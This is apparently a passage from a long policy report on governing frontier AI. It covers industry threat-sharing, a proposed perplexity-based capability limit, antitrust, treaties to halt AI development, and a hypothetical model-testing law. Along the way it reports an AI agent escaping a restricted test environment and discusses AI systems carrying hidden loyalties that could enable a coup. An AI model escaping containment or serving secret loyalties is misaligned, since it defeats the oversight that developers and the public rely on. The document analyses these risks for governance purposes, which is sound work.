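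The forum's main reply to its critics is that a hash never removes anything automatically. It also commissioned a human rights assessment for the 2021 review, and outside researchers studied the database's criteria and accuracy in 2024, according to GIFCT (2025). Members have deleted hashes they no longer considered necessary. These reforms make the rules clearer, but they don't let outsiders inspect the entries. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) summarizes a discussion in which participants still wanted independent oversight and a way to challenge wrongful removals, though one thought that not using such databases would probably harm human rights more than using them.

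On the scale used for the government schemes, the database scores 1 for purpose because its scope grew through published decisions. It scores 0 for compulsion because platforms can evidently operate without joining, and 0 for control because the founders have been in charge from the start.

### What AI companies share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about ways around their models' safeguards, people trying to attack or misuse the models, and newly discovered abilities that could cause serious harm. The forum has announced these categories but does not publish the individual warnings, some of which would help attackers.

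A mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken hash. It may waste engineers' time or make a model refuse harmless requests, but it doesn't remove anyone's work from the internet. Exclusion is the larger concern. When the forum began, it invited only organizations that developed frontier models and showed a strong commitment to safety, and its members decided what those terms meant. A small developer outside the forum may learn later than its largest competitors about a weakness its model shares with theirs.

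Outsiders also struggle to check what happens inside each company. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. An auditor of any joint limit would face the same difficulty, because the details that would convince the public are often those that would help a competitor.

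Anthropic has started to publish more about itself, including the share of its research that AI performs and how it divides its computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to what its own risk teams have.

### A proposed limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what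 would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Their suggested measure, perplexity, came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Stanciuc (2026) had reported his call for shared limits a week earlier, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the next three words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is about 1.39. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

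Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores, even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR who was unsure whether perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than counting computing power, which misses gains in efficiency.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects to using loss alone as a limit. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to write code and solve science problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also considers loss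 easy to game, and expects a limit on it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which a company already at the limit could use to make its models much more capable without changing their loss.

No company had announced a joint limit by early December. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed, and stressed how hard it would be to get all the leading developers to agree.

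### From a shared measure to a condition of business

A common score would be useful to people who had no part in designing it. An insurer could charge more to cover a developer that had not accepted the limits, and a bank could refuse to buy that developer's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum and also rent out computing power, so they could make the limits a condition of service. No cloud company, insurer or large customer has reportedly done any of this. These possibilities are inferred from how other voluntary systems have spread. For example, Nvidia's chip-tracking software became a condition for some of its customers within a year.

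The capability limit would restrain the leading companies first. If it were set at a perplexity of 4 (lower is better), a company at 4.1 would soon have to stop, while a start-up at 5 could keep improving and catch up. The cost of proving compliance is more likely than the limit to protect large companies from competition. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but a quarter of the revenue of one earning $20 million. The signatories could also keep out competitors if they got to judge whether a newcomer's safeguards were good enough.

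Joint limits could also affect everyone else through the law. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety evaluations can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They cite Anthropic's 2024 response to a proposed California law, in which the company argued against legislating "too prescriptively, too early", partly because AI testing was immature. They do not argue that the tests are useless, and a company can sincerely believe that a law is premature. But if legislators later adopted the companies' limits, developers that had never joined the agreement would have to obey them.

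### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and good intentions are a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. AI companies that warn each other about attacks remain free to compete, but an agreement not to build a better model restricts competition directly.

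Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The law punishes agreements but allows companies to reach the same decision independently, so the subscribers would have to show more than similar public statements. Pachocki's proposal that each company adopt the common limits individually may be easier to defend than a signed contract.

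In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance can explain which conversations are safe while leaving courts free to punish a cartel. But it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. Congress wrote a narrow antitrust exemption into the 2015 cyber threat-sharing law. That exemption does not protect price-fixing or discussions of future competitive plans, so a similar one would cover warnings about attacks on AI models, but probably not talks about when to train the next model.

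### What would separate a safety agreement from a cartel?

The case for joint limits is that a company that slows down alone may only fall behind. Suppose two companies each get 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 2 and the other gets 10. Whatever the other does, each company does better by racing, yet both would prefer to slow down together. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. An agreement could remove much of that disadvantage, as long as the companies could verify compliance and no outsider was close behind.

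The same agreement could let market leaders spend less on research and improve their products more slowly. Four terms would help show which kind of agreement it was.

| Term | Extremist-content database | Proposed capability limits |
|---|---|---|
| Open membership | Platforms that meet published conditions, which some small companies cannot | No procedure for joining |
| Published criteria | Yes | A suggested measure, but no first limit |
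| Outside audit | Researchers have reviewed the rules, but outsiders cannot inspect entries | No auditor named |
| Appeal | To the company that removed the content | None described |

Open membership does not help developers who cannot afford to join, so the largest companies could pay for small developers' audits or exempt models far below the limit. Published criteria would let developers check in advance whether they comply, which they cannot do with the US government's secret testing framework.

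Audits can fail even when companies accept them. Douek writes that Yahoo and Google helped found the Global Network Initiative, which checks whether technology companies respect privacy and free expression. Its checks did not reveal how much data many members were sharing with the US government. The public learned this from Edward Snowden, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a founding member, resigned. An auditor of capability limits would need the right to report that a company had withheld evidence, a right METR had at Anthropic. The auditor's funding should not depend on the company's approval.

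Appeals would matter most to a developer that lost access to computing power because the signatories considered its safeguards inadequate. If the signatories also heard the appeal, the developer's competitors would be deciding whether it could compete. An outside panel could hear the appeal instead and give written reasons for its decision. The cloud company could keep supplying computing power at the existing level until the panel decided.

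## How much central control does governing advanced AI need?

A voluntary agreement among AI companies would not stop a developer that refused to sign it. If one such developer could cause a catastrophe, somebody would need the power to stop it and anyone else who might do the same. Some researchers therefore want authorities far stronger than any existing testing center or chip registry. Others think such strong authorities could cause a catastrophe themselves.

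### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones do some harm, and a black ball by default destroys the civilization that draws it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that once people draw it, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world has left what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

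Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million were determined to use one, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide, and punishing them afterwards would not save the cities they attacked. States would need what Bostrom calls preventive policing, which is surveillance close enough to catch people while they prepare an attack. In the most extreme version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI software looks for suspicious activity, and officers review what it finds. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

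Surveillance would not help if the danger came from governments, for example if a new weapon gave an advantage to whichever country struck first. Preventing this kind of danger would require global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they had powerful reasons not to.

Bostrom does not recommend building either system. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He also concedes that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. How much the hypothesis supports strong central powers depends on how likely it is to be true. The urn metaphor makes discovery look like luck, but governments and funders can steer research away from a dangerous line of work before it produces anything.

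Governing advanced AI may require much less surveillance than preventing homemade bombs. As long as training a dangerous model takes thousands of specialized chips, authorities can monitor data centers instead of people, but they would have to monitor homes if home computers could train one.

### What an international halt would require

Several researchers have drafted treaties to stop AI development before it reaches that point. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium that borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give far more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders expect superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive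 tasks) to cause human extinction if it is built with anything like present methods.

| Area | What the draft agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Training | A ban above 10²⁴ calculations, and approval by American and Chinese inspectors above 10²² |
| Chips | Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, moves to a monitored site |
| Shut-off | Monitoring may include a way to disable chips remotely if inspectors cannot verify their use |
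| Research | Governments must prevent prohibited work, including publishing, teaching or funding it |
| Researchers | Officials may interview them and track where they work |
| Enforcement | Sanctions first, then other means of disrupting a dangerous project |

An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Both would have to consent to any new decision, and either could veto the technical staff. Either country's inspectors could also refuse a training run anywhere in the coalition. Requiring both governments' consent lets either one easily block an action that neither could approve alone.

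The research ban, which looks like the most extreme provision, follows from how quickly AI training is becoming more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, about half a chip could do in three years what 16 chips do now, and inspectors would have to check ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research. Restricting those people now could therefore spare everyone else from surveillance later.

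Keeping the restrictions narrow would be difficult. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical staff could immediately change the training limits and the boundaries of banned research for 30 days. The halt would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Britain's wartime identity card law had a similarly open-ended limit, and it outlasted the war.

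Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the alternative is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence first and perhaps one to ten people would control it. That comparison assumes that superintelligence is near and that its owners could control it. If it is decades away, the monitoring would create its own dangers long before it could prevent that concentration of power.

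If superintelligence is near, the plan may already be out of date. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could, governments would also have to control how people used them, which is more invasive. By late 2026, AI was doing part of Anthropic's research. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for a halt does not exist, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

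### Could the powers themselves cause the catastrophe?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a country, even an established democracy. Someone planning a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. A head of government could replace them with AI systems loyal only to the leader. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

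A halt would reduce this danger by preventing anyone from building such a model. A single national AI project would increase it, and so would a review process that let a few officials use new models while everyone else waited. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems, so that none has them alone.

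People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. It compares a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. It also warns that if AI takes most jobs, having the government share out the proceeds could make things worse, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer needs them.

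The comparison with oil has exceptions. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, because it already had strong institutions. That is a reason to establish limits on government before AI changes where its money comes from. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the scenarios of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled before AI could do most jobs, governments would still need their citizens.

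### When fewer people can refuse

Both arguments rely on a claim about enforcement. Governments have always needed many people to watch and coerce a population, and those people can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues describe two resulting limits, both of which AI could remove: a government must avoid antagonizing its security forces, and individual officers can disobey orders.

Suppose everyone in a city of one million wears one of Bostrom's tags, and software sends one minute of each person's day to an officer for review. The city needs about 2,083 officers working eight-hour shifts. If better software clears 99% of these clips without an officer, 21 officers are enough. Now suppose the mayor orders the officers to track political opponents, and each officer has a 1% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. At least one of 2,083 officers would almost certainly do so, but with 21 officers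 the chance falls to about 19%. The mayor would also find it much easier to choose 21 loyal people than 2,083.

The dispute over American tax records supports part of this claim. IRS lawyers delayed the transfer of addresses to ICE by refusing to approve it, but Treasury officials needed only one other person's approval. Ordinary software did the matching that clerks would once have done by hand, so few people were in a position to object. AI could also replace people in tasks that require judgment, such as reading messages and deciding whom to investigate.

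There is much less evidence about physical force. ICE still needed officers to find and detain the people whose addresses it received. An automated force large enough to make the consent of police and soldiers irrelevant is still a forecast, but the change would be hard to reverse if it happened.

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders and to record every instruction they receive. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal, and records deter abuse only if someone independent reads them.

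Laws can directly preserve some of people's ability to refuse by requiring a named official to approve each search or arrest and limiting how many one official may approve in a day. With a limit of 50, approving ICE's request for 1.28 million addresses would have taken 25,600 working days of officials' time. Such a rule would also slow legitimate investigations, so it suits powers that governments should use sparingly.

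### Ways to need less control

One alternative is to make society better at withstanding attacks and accidents, so that preventing every one matters less. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks and want it to become central. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by people and organizations than by the technology. Two of them set out this view earlier in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

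Fixing vulnerable software or preparing hospitals for a pandemic gives officials little power over anyone, and it also helps against dangers unrelated to AI. But Scher and colleagues argue that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and infeasible to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might get powerful models before defenders were ready.

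Resilience also needs some coordination. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that the benefits of resilience are spread widely while its costs fall on a few, so organizations invest too little in it. Mengesha proposes advance commitments, shared protocols and permanent forums to coordinate a response. A government can also limit its control to a single industry. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so individuals would not need their own synthesis machines.

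Another option is to let private bodies do much of the regulating. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize and oversee several private certifiers, with developers free to choose whether to take part. Developers that meet a certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Because the certifiers compete, a developer that one treats unfairly could go to another, and no single office could block every developer.

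Only members receive the legal protection, and this could make membership mandatory in practice if insurers or large customers began to require certification. Competition among certifiers can also reward leniency, a danger Ball tries to limit through government oversight. People harmed by a customer's misuse would lose some of their right to sue the developer.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) suggests sharing ownership. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. The American member began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from other members. A similar AI project would give other countries a reason to join instead of racing, and would let them restrain its leader.

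A shared AI project would put the most powerful models in one place. Shared ownership did not protect Swift from governments with legal power over it, and the country that hosted the project's data centers could likewise have more power than its votes gave it. Putting essential parts in several countries would reduce that risk, but it would also create more places from which someone could steal a model.

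### Can binding law restrain officials?

A clear mandatory law can restrain officials better than the voluntary schemes that people who fear central power often prefer. The law has to list what officials may demand, and a court can hold them to that list. If a voluntary scheme's terms are secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials have exceeded them.

A law can come to cover more companies without anyone amending it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold like this covers smaller and smaller companies. If the price halved every year, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $3 million after five years. Legislators dealt with this by also requiring that the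 training cost at least $100 million for the bill to apply.

The limit also missed some capable models. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. A spending threshold is harder to evade and spares small developers, but it opens much more of a company's work to officials.

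The wording of the bills in Congress on reviewing AI models determines whether they would restrain officials. The Chip Security Act, for example, would let the Commerce Department later impose chip controls that nobody has yet specified, so even a binding law can authorize central control to grow after it passes.

The government's older legal powers are also a problem, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. A testing law would restrain the government only if no other law let it block a model on safety grounds.

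### A testing law, worked through

Suppose Congress requires every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research to give government testers access to its leading models 30 days before release. The figures and rules below are invented.

| Term | Rule | What safety gains | What safety loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A separate testing agency keeps the results, and the model stays on the company's computers | Companies reveal more, and thieves have fewer copies to steal | Intelligence agencies may miss a link to a threat they know about |
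| Banned uses | No use for other investigations, government contracts or choosing a company's customers, except evidence of a planned mass killing | Companies have less reason to hide bad results | Some lesser crimes go unpunished |
| Blocking | Only a court can block a release, at the agency's request | Evidence has to survive a challenge | A judge may reject a correct warning |
| Appeal | The company gets written reasons, and a higher court decides within 14 days | Mistakes in the tests come to light | More people learn dangerous details |
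| Expiry | The power ends after five years, but the bans on using old data continue | Congress has an occasion to replace outdated tests | Testing could lapse at a dangerous time |
| Emergency | The agency can pause a model for seven days without a court | Officials can act within hours | A pause cannot recall a model that people have downloaded |

Separate custody works only if the agency can resist the rest of the government. Congress could give its director a fixed term, but presidents have claimed the right to dismiss such officials. Deleting raw test records after two years would be a firmer protection, because a new director could not then hand them over. But researchers also could not recheck old results when a new danger appeared.

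The exception for a planned mass killing is included from the start because a government is likely to break a promise with no exceptions when the first terrible case arises, as Singapore did. Any wider exception should require a new vote in Congress.

Courts would also need a standard of proof, and one that sounds reasonable could keep the law from blocking any dangerous models. Suppose companies submit 200 models over several years and ten are dangerous. The test catches nine of the ten but also flags 19 of the 190 safe ones, so only about a third of the 28 flagged models are dangerous. If judges had to find that danger was more likely than not, and had no other evidence, they would release all 28. If a one-in-four chance of danger were enough, they would block all 28, including the 19 safe ones.

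The law could use both standards. A one-in-four chance that a model is dangerous would justify a 60-day delay, during which a second team would test it in a different way. If the second test had the same error rates as the first, it would flag about eight of the nine dangerous models and two of the 19 safe ones. Roughly 80% of the models flagged twice would be dangerous, so judges could block them for longer under the stricter standard. About 17 safe models would be delayed for up to 60 days, and two of the ten dangerous ones would reach the public. If both tests had the same blind spots, the second would help much less.

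The law must also define danger. It could use SB 1047's threshold of mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The agency should have to show that the release would add to the risk that available models already pose. This requirement would have forced the government to answer Anthropic's claim that much weaker models could produce the result that worried officials. But developers could still release a series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, without any one adding enough risk to be blocked. Comparing each model with those available two years earlier would make this harder.

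In an emergency, the agency would have to tell the court within 24 hours and could not renew a pause on the same evidence. It would have to try the mildest measure that could work, such as turning off one capability. Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days in June, so a seven-day limit on pauses is a real restriction. Officials facing a complicated attack might find it too short. They could ask the court for more time, but a judge would have to be available every day. They would also need plans for dangers that no pause can stop, including contacts at power companies and hospitals.

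A year before the law expired, an outside evaluator would publish how many models the agency had tested, delayed and blocked, and how many delays had proved unnecessary. Legislators would then have these figures before voting on an extension, though they might still extend the law without debate, as Congress did with the cyber threat-sharing law.

The law would do little about models that a company used only internally, which could have the kind of hidden capabilities that worry Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Congress could close that gap by giving testers continuous access to the companies' research, but the agency would then hold some of the most valuable secrets in the world, which would make taking control of it far more tempting. The law also wouldn't bind developers abroad. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might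 catch up in about six months.
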